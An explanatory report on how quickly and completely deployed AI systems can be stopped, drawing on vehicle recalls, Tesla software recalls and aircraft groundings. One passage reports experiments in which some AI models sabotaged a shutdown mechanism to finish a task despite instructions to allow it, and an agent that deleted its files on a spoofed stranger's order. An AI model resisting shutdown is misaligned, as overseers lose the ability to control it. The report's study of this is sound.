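# Stopping AI Systems Already in Use: Evidence from Recalls, Groundings and Remote Shutdowns

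## What it takes to stop a system already in use

Governments and companies sometimes have to stop a product that people already use. A regulator may ground a type of aircraft, or a carmaker may recall cars with bad brakes. The same need now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because a developer can release a model to millions of people and learn only afterwards that it is dangerous. How quickly and completely could anyone then stop it?

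The time it takes to stop a system already in use varies widely. Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and disabled two of its Claude AI models for every user late that same day (Fortune, 2026). Car recalls take much longer. The *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives a repair rate of 62.1% for the major makers' recalls of 2018 to 2022, a little over a year after repairs became available. Some of the remaining cars will be scrapped unrepaired.

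The two figures measure different acts, though, because Anthropic ended the use of its models, whereas a recalled car usually stays on the road until its owner brings it in.

### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Take an invented case, an electric scooter whose latest software sometimes makes the brakes fail.

A *recall* is a formal action to correct or take back a product already in users' hands. A scooter maker, for example, writes to owners and offers a free repair, and owners may go on riding in the meantime. A *grounding* is an order that aircraft, or another fleet, may not operate until a condition is met. A city might forbid anyone to ride the scooters until an inspector has passed the brakes. The scooters still work, so the order stops them only if people obey it. In a *rollback*, the maker returns to an earlier version, such as last month's software, and the scooters keep running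 without the new fault. A *restriction of use* keeps them running within narrower limits, such as a top speed of 10 km/h. *Remote disablement* stops a device or service from working by a command sent from a distance. The maker could lock every motor over the mobile network, whether or not the rider agrees.

An *over-the-air update* is new software that a maker sends to a device over a network, without a workshop visit. It can repair the device, limit its speed or lock it, so knowing that a maker "sent an update" is not enough to tell whether anything was stopped.

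Legal terms for removing a product do not always mean that people stop using it. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a recall of a food, drug or medical device means its removal or correction, and a correction can be a repair or a new label that leaves the product where it is. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The same article defines *withdrawal* as measures to prevent further supply, which do not affect systems that customers already have.

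An AI company that controls access to its model has more options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, group them into limits on users, on the frequency of requests, on features and on kinds of use, with shutdown as the last resort. In one of their scenarios, political groups use agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of prompts per hour, except for safety-critical customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services, and the model is still running when the scenario ends. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies controls on AI models in use, likewise distinguishes between slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring one version of a model and closing the whole platform.

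### The five stages of stop time

*Stop time* runs from the first sign of danger to the moment the units have stopped. Its five stages are detection, decision, order, execution and confirmation.

A problem is detected only when someone recognises the warning sign. With AI, this can happen long after release, because users may extend a model in ways nobody tested. Recognition can also be hard in principle. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step looks like a reason to stop it.

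People can see a danger and still not act on it. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and no one pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone could use, before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later. Professionals also hesitate. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so.

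Once the decision to stop a system is made, someone with the authority to do so must give the order, and that person may not be the one who saw the danger. Under US workplace-safety law, Perez notes, inspectors cannot shut a plant even when they see that workers are in immediate danger. Only a federal court can order that, at the request of the Secretary of Labor. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impractical.

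Execution means carrying out the decision to stop the system. In a US vehicle recall, the maker has up to 60 days to notify owners by post, and the replacement part may not exist yet. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set sequence, because cutting the power at once can cause the chemical release they want to avoid.

Confirmation means checking that the units have stopped. US rules for food and drug recalls, reproduced in FindLaw's *Recall strategy*, set five levels of checking. At Level A, someone contacts every recipient of the product. Levels B to D require contacting only a sample of recipients, down to 10% and then 2%. Level E requires no check, so the firm has no way of knowing whether it got everything back.

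O'Brien and colleagues divide the work differently, into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation happens before an emergency and is probably where most time can be saved, because a company that has already settled who may shut a model down, and on what evidence, does not have to argue about it during one. Recovery, which follows the shutdown, matters here mainly because a decision-maker who sees no way to restore the system will be slower to order a stop.

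### Reaching every unit, and making it obey

*Coverage* is the share of all units or copies that a stop reaches. *Remaining units* are those still running after the stop has had its full effect. The closest official equivalent to coverage is NHTSA's completion rate for recalls, which is the share of recalled vehicles that have been repaired, not counting those that makers report as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach. Suppose a maker recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 630 and reports 100 as exported. The completion rate is 630 out of 900, or 70%. Coverage is 630 out of 1,000, or 63%, because it also counts the exported cars, which still have the defect.

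Coverage depends on the *control channel*, the link through which whoever orders a stop can reach each unit or copy and make it stop. A letter reaches a car's owner but doesn't force anyone to act. A mobile connection can reach the car and stop it, until the owner disconnects the link.

Stopping AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, needs particular care. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The set-ups were artificial, and Perez notes that they show the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Agents can also stop when they shouldn't. One shut itself down and deleted its files when told to by a stranger who had changed his display name to match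 the owner's. Perez concludes that a stop should work through controls that the agent cannot alter. A model only produces output, which a conventional program turns into actions, and an engineer can revoke that program's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model produces. Even then, an agent that works across several services may keep running on one after being stopped on another.

Stopping a system can also cause harm. A system is in a *safe state* if stopping it there does no harm. A car parked off the road is in a safe state, unlike one stopped in the fast lane. The EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, the law does not define what counts as safe. For a model that a hospital relies on, a safe state would presumably include another way of doing the work.

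### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A *hosted model* runs on computers that its maker or a cloud partner controls, and people use it over a network. The service itself is the control channel, because every request passes through those computers. A user who disconnects to avoid a stop also loses access to the model.

A model's *weights* are the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such releases as irreversible because people can run, change and share the weights on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view and adds that the risks cross borders.

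*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI rolled back an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights. In the EU's terms, a developer can withdraw an open-weight model by taking down its own download page, which makes the model harder to find. It cannot recall the model, because no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

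A hosted model stays under its developer's control only while nobody else has the weights, and a theft or a careless partner can end that control. O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to keep control of access. They exclude open models from their scheme because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on those models.

### Speed against coverage

Suppose two fleets each have 100,000 faulty units. The operator of fleet A notices the fault after 10 days and immediately stops every unit. The operator of fleet B notices after 1 day and immediately stops 99% of the units, but the other 1% never stop. A simple measure of the danger is exposure in unit-days, where one unit-day is one faulty unit running for one day.

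Fleet A's 100,000 units run for 10 days, accumulating 1,000,000 unit-days, and then stop. Fleet B accumulates 100,000 unit-days on the first day, and its 1,000 remaining units then add 1,000 every day.

| End of day | Fleet A, total unit-days | Fleet B, total unit-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 109,000 |
| 365 | 1,000,000 | 464,000 |
| 901 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
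| 1,825 | 1,000,000 | 1,924,000 |

B's total passes A's after day 901, or about two and a half years. The size of the fleets doesn't affect this result. If A stops on day *a*, B stops on day *b*, and a share *r* of B keeps running, the totals meet on day *b* + (*a* − *b*)/*r*, which here is 1 + 9/0.01. If 5% of B kept running, the totals would meet on day 181. With 0.1%, they would take more than 24 years to meet, and most scooters or cars would have worn out by then.

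This calculation makes sense for a fault like bad brakes. Each unit adds its own harm to the total, so a stop that reaches 99% of units prevents about 99% of the harm still to come. If early detection leads to a stop that misses a few units, total harm will stay lower for quite a long time than it would with a later stop that reaches every unit. Many AI failures are also of this kind, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to some of the people who ask.

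The sum is misleading when a single copy can cause the whole harm. If each unit has a one-in-a-million chance per day of setting off one disaster that affects everybody, the chance that it has happened after *E* unit-days is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*E*. For fleet A, that chance is 63% and stays there once the fleet has stopped. For fleet B, it is under 10% after the first day but keeps rising, matching fleet A's on day 901 and reaching about 98% after ten years.

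Random chance is an optimistic assumption. Someone who wants to use a model to design a biological weapon will look for a remaining copy or will have kept one, and needs only one. People can also copy software, unlike scooters, so one remaining copy can become a thousand. A stop with 99% coverage may delay this kind of harm, which can be very valuable if others use the time to prepare, but only full coverage removes the danger.

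### What the evidence can establish

Recall records are the best source on coverage because there are so many of them. In 2023, NHTSA handled 1,000 recalls involving over 39 million vehicles and items of equipment. But manufacturers supply the counts, and NHTSA cannot verify them. The counts also measure repairs, so they don't show whether an unrepaired car is still being driven.

Reports on grounded aircraft and suspended robotaxis are better evidence on stop time, since they often give a date or an hour for each stage. Accidental mass stoppages show that one fault or message can halt many machines at once, and what happens when there is no safe state. They provide no evidence of how long a decision to stop takes, because nobody decided to stop the machines. Cases in which makers disabled products remotely show how well the control channel works when owners want it closed.

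Switch-offs of hosted AI models are the closest precedents for stopping an AI system already in use, but there are few of them, and their results do not apply to weights on other people's computers. Because nobody can monitor downloaded models centrally, failing to find a copy of withdrawn weights is weak evidence that none survive, although finding one proves that the withdrawal was incomplete. Emergency plans and laws establish what a company has promised or what an official may order, but not whether the stop would work. News reports also need care. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses in thousands of reported AI incidents and warn that a reported response may be only an announcement.

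Case reports of stops are also biased because they leave out the cases where nobody stopped the system. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, there was no stop at all.

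## Recall records: workshop repairs and over-the-air updates

Car recalls are much better documented than AI incidents because US rules require manufacturers to count the cars they repair and to keep reporting the count for about five years. In most recalls, the owner has to take the car to a dealer. In a growing number, the manufacturer sends new software to the car, and the owner has to do almost nothing. Comparing the two kinds of recall shows how much of the delay comes from owners and how much occurs before any owner hears of the problem.

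### How a US recall runs

A recall starts when the manufacturer, or less often NHTSA, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before manufacturers build them (Congressional Research Service, 2020), so it often learns of a defect from cars already on the road.

The manufacturer then has five working days to notify NHTSA, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. The notice, called a Part 573 report, identifies the vehicles, describes the danger and sets out the free remedy. If the repair isn't ready by the 60-day deadline for writing to owners, the manufacturer sends an interim warning and a second letter once the repair is ready. Most repairs are ready within the 60 days, but NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) includes one recall in which owners waited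 911 days. The manufacturer then reports its repairs every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

NHTSA can order a recall, but the law first gives the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is no defect, so the agency usually gets a recall by asking for one. It can also order a manufacturer to write to owners again, but federal law doesn't require owners to have the repair done. Dealers may sell used cars with open recalls, although nobody may sell a new car or rent out any car with one. For the worst defects, owners get a "do not drive" warning, which they don't have to follow.

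### How many cars get repaired

NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives the newest official average completion rate, 65.8%, for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The 62.1% for the major makers covers only 2018 to 2022. Both averages weight each recall by its size and describe "mature" recalls, those with at least five quarters of reports.

Vehicle age matters more to repair rates than anything else NHTSA has measured. When the oldest car in a recall was at most three years old, owners had 84.1% of the cars repaired by the fifth quarter. The rate was 62.6% when the oldest car was four to nine years old, and 34.2% when it was ten or more. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer knows who bought them, while older cars change hands and go to independent garages. The age groups are crude because manufacturers report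 only one total per recall, so NHTSA has to sort each recall by its oldest vehicle. A recall of 99,000 new cars and 1,000 very old ones would count as old.

Repair rates were also lower when the repair was delayed. About 67% of cars were repaired when the repair was available within 60 days of the report to NHTSA, compared with about 45% when it took a year. Some owners presumably gave up after being told to wait, although NHTSA has no data to prove it.

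The agency tested 13 possible predictors on 3,297 recalls, covering 336 million vehicles, and kept three: the age of the oldest car, the delay before the repair, and the manufacturer. A model built on these came within ten percentage points of the true rate for only 61% of the recalls. Differences between manufacturers, such as Subaru's average of over 80% and BMW's of 49%, are particularly hard to interpret because the companies were recalling different cars for different faults.

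Completion rates also leave out cars that the manufacturer reports as unreachable, which can make a large difference in recalls of older cars. Manufacturers classed up to 30% of the vehicles in the Takata airbag recalls as unreachable. When 30% are left out, a completion rate of 80% covers only 56% of all the recalled vehicles.

The danger from these missing cars depends on where they are. Scrapped cars can't hurt anyone, but exported ones can, and some "unreachable" cars are probably still in use at home. One participant in NHTSA's study found that as many as half of the vehicles in transit were mistakenly labeled unreachable. One manufacturer estimated that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices, even by certified mail.

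### Takata: more than a decade of replacing airbags

Inflators fill airbags with gas in a crash. Inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata could burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. By GAO's count, they had killed 27 people and injured more than 400 in the United States by January 2024. The recall had by then grown to 67 million airbags from 19 manufacturers.

Honda was recalling some of the cars as early as 2008. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that by November 2014 Honda and Toyota, which had the most cars under recall, had each repaired fewer than 6% of them. NHTSA wanted the regional recalls extended to the whole country. Takata objected that this would worsen a shortage of replacement parts and could itself lead to deaths. The argument served Takata's interests, but it had some merit, because each part fitted to a low-risk car in a cool state was unavailable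 for a high-risk car in Florida.

NHTSA responded in November 2015 by taking over the schedule. It ranked the cars by age and by exposure to heat and humidity, which make the inflators more dangerous, and directed parts to the riskiest first. It also appointed an independent monitor, the former prosecutor John Buretta. Despite these measures, more than 7 million of the nearly 20 million inflators that manufacturers were supposed to replace by the end of 2017 were still in cars after the deadline, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018).

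In September 2016, a 50-year-old woman died in California after the inflator in her 2001 Honda Civic ruptured in a crash. Automotive Fleet reported that the car was first recalled in 2008 and that nobody had done the repair.

In mid-September 2017, 25 million of the 43 million recalled Takata inflators still needed replacing, according to Insurance Journal (2017). At the end of 2018 the Las Vegas Review-Journal gave the figure as 16.7 million out of 50 million, and in July 2020 the Congressional Research Service still counted nearly 16 million. The backlog shrank little after 2018 because the recall was growing almost as fast as manufacturers made repairs. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) records 7.5 million repairs in 2019 alone, but another 10 million inflators were due to join the recall that January. By January 2024, more than eight years after NHTSA took charge, the completion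 rate was almost 80%.

Some groups of vehicles had much higher repair rates. NHTSA reported that 6% of the 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning had been repaired by January 2018 and 82% by October. The rate for the highest-risk Hondas, from model years 2001 to 2003, reached 96%. The warning probably wasn't the only cause, since manufacturers in the Takata recalls were also offering towing, loan cars and repairs at the owner's home. But the Rangers were twelve years old, and a rise of 76 percentage points in ten months is far outside the usual range for old vehicles.

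Ordinary letters worked poorly partly because people did not understand what they meant. The monitor's team interviewed owners who had received several notices and often could not remember any of them. Many thought that the airbag might only fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would protect them. Notices worked better when they used words like "kill" and "explode" instead of "defective", and when they came from a sender that owners trusted. When state motor-vehicle departments wrote to owners on their own letterhead, repair rates were two to three times those from the manufacturers' notices alone. A toll-road operator in Virginia emailed about 37,000 account holders and got completion rates eight to ten times higher than those from other outreach.

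These multiples come from pilot projects and don't show the starting rate, so a tenfold rise could mean an increase from 1% to only 10%. Results from four states may be a better guide to what reminders can do at scale. The states used NHTSA grants to tell drivers about open recalls, mostly when they renewed their registration. They sent notices of 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of them repaired, or about one in five.

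Australia went further by temporarily barring unrepaired Takata cars from registration, and reached a completion rate of 99.9%. A registration office is a much stronger control channel than a letter because owners have to go through it to keep driving legally. NHTSA is wary of copying the ban because older cars more often belong to people with low incomes, who may have no other way to get to work.

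### Software recalls at Tesla

An over-the-air update leaves the owner with little to do in a recall. The clearest example is the recall for a fault that lasted less than two days. Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla released a new version of its software to customers testing Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes what happened next.

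On Sunday morning drivers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking, which could cause a car behind to hit them. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. For cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault and traced it to a break in communication between two chips when the car came out of standby. They tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday Tesla decided the episode counted as a recall. When it filed its recall report on Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected version or a later one, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

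Tesla planned to mail the owners' letters on 28 December, two months after nearly every car was fixed, so anyone timing this stop from the date of the recall notice would miss it. The rollback also left some cars without automatic emergency braking until the new version arrived, which was presumably safer than braking at random but less safe than having a working system.

Not every software recall can be expected to reach 99.8% coverage within a week. These cars had all downloaded the faulty version over the air in the previous few days, so they all had a working connection, and the fix went out through the same channel as the fault. A bad update to a hosted AI model is similar in this respect, but a fault that has been in a product for years is not.

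Two of Tesla's later recalls, in February and December 2023, involved older problems, and most of the time was spent deciding whether to recall. On 25 January 2023 NHTSA asked the company to recall Full Self-Driving Beta because of how it behaved at yellow lights, stop signs, changes of speed limit and turn-only lanes. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a recall on 7 February, and on 15 February it filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), covering 362,758 vehicles. It expected to send the update "in the coming weeks". The remedy was an improved version, and the filing describes no shutdown in the meantime. Tesla filed before sending the update, so it could not yet report what share of cars had received it. The company had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, the earliest from May 2019.

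The December recall was far larger and concerned Autopilot, a simpler system that combines cruise control with automatic steering. The risk was that drivers would stop paying attention. After investigating for more than two years, NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about its concerns on 16 October 2023. Eight weeks later, on 12 December, Tesla filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which covered 2,031,220 vehicles. The later counts are in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) and its 2025 edition.

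| Quarter | Cars updated | Share of recall | Not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| July–September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| October–December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| January–March 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98.4% | 32,371 |
| October–December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

The January–March 2025 row is the fifth quarterly report, the point at which NHTSA usually measures completion. Completion was 98.4%, compared with 65.8% for recalls in general. Most Teslas on the road in 2023 were only a few years old, so the 84.1% rate for new cars is a fairer comparison. Against that rate, the gain is about 14 percentage points, and the share left unrepaired falls from about one car in six to one in sixty. NHTSA's method puts this recall in the oldest age group because it includes cars built in 2012. The average for that group is 34.2%,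 and comparing the recall with it overstates the advantage of software updates.

Tesla updated only 1,858 cars in the final quarter of 2025, and at that pace the remaining 23,728 would take more than three years. Because Tesla reported no cars as unreachable or removed from the recall, the completion rate equals coverage in this case. But it is hard to believe that none of the two million cars has been scrapped or destroyed in an accident. Some of those not yet updated may no longer exist, so coverage of the cars still running is probably a little higher.

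No published study seems to compare over-the-air recalls with workshop recalls of similar cars and similar faults. The closest evidence is a remark by NHTSA officials to GAO that over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners have so little to do. The officials added that such recalls were still a small share of the total. The agency's own statistical work doesn't settle the question, because the 13 factors it tested did not include how a remedy reaches the car. Data from one manufacturer with an unusually well-connected fleet is weak evidence about software recalls in general, but the gap in completion rates is large and the reason for it is clear.

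### Updated cars that still crashed

A recall's completion rate shows how many vehicles received the remedy, but not whether it works. NHTSA soon had doubts about the remedy in the Autopilot recall. Its original investigation had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed that investigation because Tesla had agreed to the recall, and opened an inquiry into the recall the same day.

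NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes since the update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, the car struck something or someone in its path in nine of these crashes and lost grip on the road in six.

The other five followed a pattern that the recall was meant to address. A driver who nudged the steering wheel could switch off the automatic steering without noticing, while the cruise control kept driving the car forward. Tesla's remedy included a setting that makes the nudge cancel both functions, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises the steering is off. But on cars already in use, the setting was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Tesla could therefore count a car as remedied even if this setting had never been switched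 on.

NHTSA also found no difference in when the old and new software began warning drivers to pay attention if the camera that watches the driver was covered. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had plainly tried to get away with the smallest remedy it could.

Twenty crashes do not prove that he is right, because two million cars will have some crashes after any remedy. Nobody can tell whether crashes became rarer without knowing the distance driven, so the investigators asked Tesla for weekly mileage with the system switched on, separately for cars with and without the update. The test with the covered camera is better evidence because it directly compares the old and new software, although it covers only one condition. NHTSA called both sets of findings preliminary. They justified an inquiry but do not show that the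 recall failed.

The same gap can occur when an AI company patches a hosted model. The company can move every user to the new version within hours and prove it, but the new version may still behave in the way the patch was meant to fix. Someone has to test the behaviour again to find out.

### Recalled cars that stay on the road

Quarterly recall counts show how coverage grows, but they are poor evidence of stop time. A car repaired in the fourteenth month of a recall was probably driven until then. Even for the Ford Rangers, the repair rate after ten months does not show how many owners stopped driving the truck on the day they read the warning.

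The limited evidence available suggests that most people keep driving recalled vehicles. About 16% of the vehicles used for ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft had open recalls in August 2022, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023). Their passengers had no way of knowing about the recalls. The ride-hailing companies that GAO interviewed suspend cars with open "do not drive" recalls from their apps until the owners have them repaired. This stops the paid trips immediately, but the owners can still drive the cars privately.

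An ordinary recall depends on millions of private owners, who each have reasons to put it off. A company that runs its own fleet, as Waymo does with its robotaxis, has no owners to persuade. Aviation regulators don't have to rely on persuasion either. When Airbus had to roll back software on its A320 family in 2025, they could forbid an aircraft to carry passengers until the airline had done the work.

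## Grounded aircraft: orders that reach a whole fleet

An aviation authority can stop a fleet because nobody may fly an aircraft without the authority's permission. In four cases between 2001 and 2025, operators carried out an order to stop flying within hours or, at most, a few days. The delays came before the orders were issued. In the worst case, the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after a fatal crash, until a second crash killed another 157 people.

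### Why the orders work

Every airliner is on a national register, and both the airline that flies it and its pilots need licences. Authorities rely on this system to enforce *airworthiness directives*, which are legal orders to inspect, repair or alter a type of aircraft. Under European law, nobody may operate an aircraft covered by a directive except as the directive requires, so an airline that skips a required repair can't legally fly the aircraft. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, states this rule at the top of *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which forced the A320 rollback.

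The authority also knows whom to contact. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sent its own version of the A320 order to all known American owners and operators, and the order bound each of them on receipt. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the order covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which about 550 might need work. Tesla's recall of December 2023 covered about a thousand times as many vehicles. Airlines also own or lease aircraft in bulk, so one message can cover hundreds of them. American Airlines flies 485 Airbus single-aisle jets, according to the data company ch-aviation (2025).

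Other countries usually follow the regulator that oversees the manufacturer. Airbus is European, so EASA acted first in 2025, and the FAA adopted its order the same day. Both agencies skipped the usual public consultation. US law allows this when waiting would be against the public interest.

### 11 September 2001: clearing the sky

An aircraft in flight can stop safely only by landing at an airport, which may be an hour away. On 11 September 2001, US controllers had to get thousands of aircraft on the ground at once.

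The first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 am and the second at about 9:03. According to the FAA chronology, the regional control centre in Boston stopped departures in its area a minute later. By 9:08 the ban covered every flight in the country going to or through New York's airspace, and at 9:25 it covered all civilian takeoffs. The order for all aircraft in the air to land followed at 9:45, 59 minutes after the first crash, when more than 4,500 aircraft were flying on instrument flight plans. The sky over the 48 contiguous states was clear by 12:15 pm, two and a half hours after the order.

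Those times are approximate. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, lists official counts of the aircraft in the air ranging from 4,300 to 4,873, and cites field reports of landings as late as 2:07 pm. Based on those reports, carrying out the order took more than four hours.

People further down the hierarchy made some of the decisions. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, a manager at the FAA's national Command Center asked headquarters whether to halt all takeoffs, and the Command Center gave the order while executives were still discussing it. Its operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered every aircraft to land after learning from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. The transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, also took responsibility for the landing order, in testimony quoted by the pilots' association AOPA.

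Officials also seem to have cleared the skies on September 11 without following a plan. The government had had one since 1971, but AIN thought the officials in charge were probably unaware of it. The landings still worked, presumably because controllers guide aircraft to airports every day. About 235 international flights landed in Canada, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001*, and the first arrivals from Europe had few choices because they lacked the fuel to turn back.

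Hijackers seized United Airlines Flight 93 at about 9:28 and ignored the order to land, flying on towards Washington until the passengers fought back and the plane crashed at 10:03. Controllers had already lost another hijacked aircraft, American Airlines Flight 77, after its transponder, the device that identifies a plane to radar, stopped transmitting. It flew east untracked for 36 minutes and hit the Pentagon. The order got about 4,500 aircraft whose pilots obeyed to land, but it did not stop the one that hijackers still controlled. It may have prevented further hijackings, and it made any aircraft still flying easier to spot. Restarting took longer than stopping. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) quotes a memo in which the head of air traffic control recalled reopening the system two days later, "a little at a time".

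### Boeing 737 MAX: a second crash before the order

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive, but it only required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. Other 737 MAXs kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

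In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, according to an analysis that a US House committee made public a year later. The agency judged that the new instructions would keep the risk acceptable until the software was ready. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

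This time other countries acted before the manufacturer's home regulator. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. Canada and the United States acted on 13 March, when most of the world's 387 aircraft were already on the ground. US airlines had only 74 of the aircraft, and the American order allowed those in the air to finish their flights, so it took a few hours to carry out.

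The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said on 12 March that a review of the data showed no systemic problem and gave no basis for a grounding, and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify one. The agency changed its position the next day because of evidence from the wreckage and a refined satellite track, which showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and descended much as the Lion Air one had. Elwell later told a Senate hearing that the United States and Canada may have been the last to ground the aircraft, but were the first to do so on the basis of data.

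This defence has some merit. Two crashes of a new model can have unrelated causes, and a regulator that doesn't know what is wrong can't tell airlines what to repair. If it often grounds aircraft on suspicion, airlines may also take its orders less seriously. But the FAA had more than suspicion. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2023 that some of the agency's engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft soon after the second crash, because the two accidents looked alike. One engineer's rough calculation implied about a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to an official the inspector general interviewed. Managers never reviewed the calculation, which was unfinished because detailed flight data were missing.

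If that risk was spread evenly over the 60 days, waiting three days carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash. The true figure was lower because most of the fleet had stopped flying by then. Still, 1.4% is a very large risk by airline safety standards, and parking 74 aircraft for three days would have cost little in comparison. Nobody died during those three days. The FAA had data when it made the fatal decision, in November 2018, to let the aircraft fly until the software was ready.

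The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, until 18 November 2020. EASA lifted its ban in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023. Boeing could not return to an earlier, safe version because MCAS had been part of the aircraft from the start.

### Boeing 737 MAX 9: grounded within a day

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The airline parked its 65 MAX 9s that night, and the next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft worldwide with the same panel.

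Each inspection took only four to eight hours, but the FAA did not approve the inspection method until 24 January, and the first aircraft returned to service two days later. US accident investigators published their explanation much later, in June 2025. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* found that nobody had properly documented the work on the panel, so no inspector had checked that it was closed correctly.

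The FAA had therefore acted about 17 months before it had a full account of the cause. The decision was easier than the one in 2019 because the hole in the side of the aircraft was obvious without satellite data. Memories of the earlier criticism probably also made it easier to act.

### Airbus A320: a rollback over one weekend

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the episode lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the accident record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

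Two computers control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Investigators sent these computers to their maker in France and the flight recorders to Washington. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computers if they ran software version L104. At worst, the elevators could move by themselves and overload the aircraft's structure. A warning came 29 days after the event.

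On Friday, 28 November, Airbus sent airlines the alert *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), signed electronically at 5:11 pm French time. Airbus told them to return to the previous version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight. A manufacturer can't enforce such an instruction, so EASA issued its emergency directive the same day. The directive took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, just under 32 hours after the alert was signed. From then on, an aircraft with the faulty version could make at most three flights, without passengers, to reach a repair site. The American order took effect when an airline received it.

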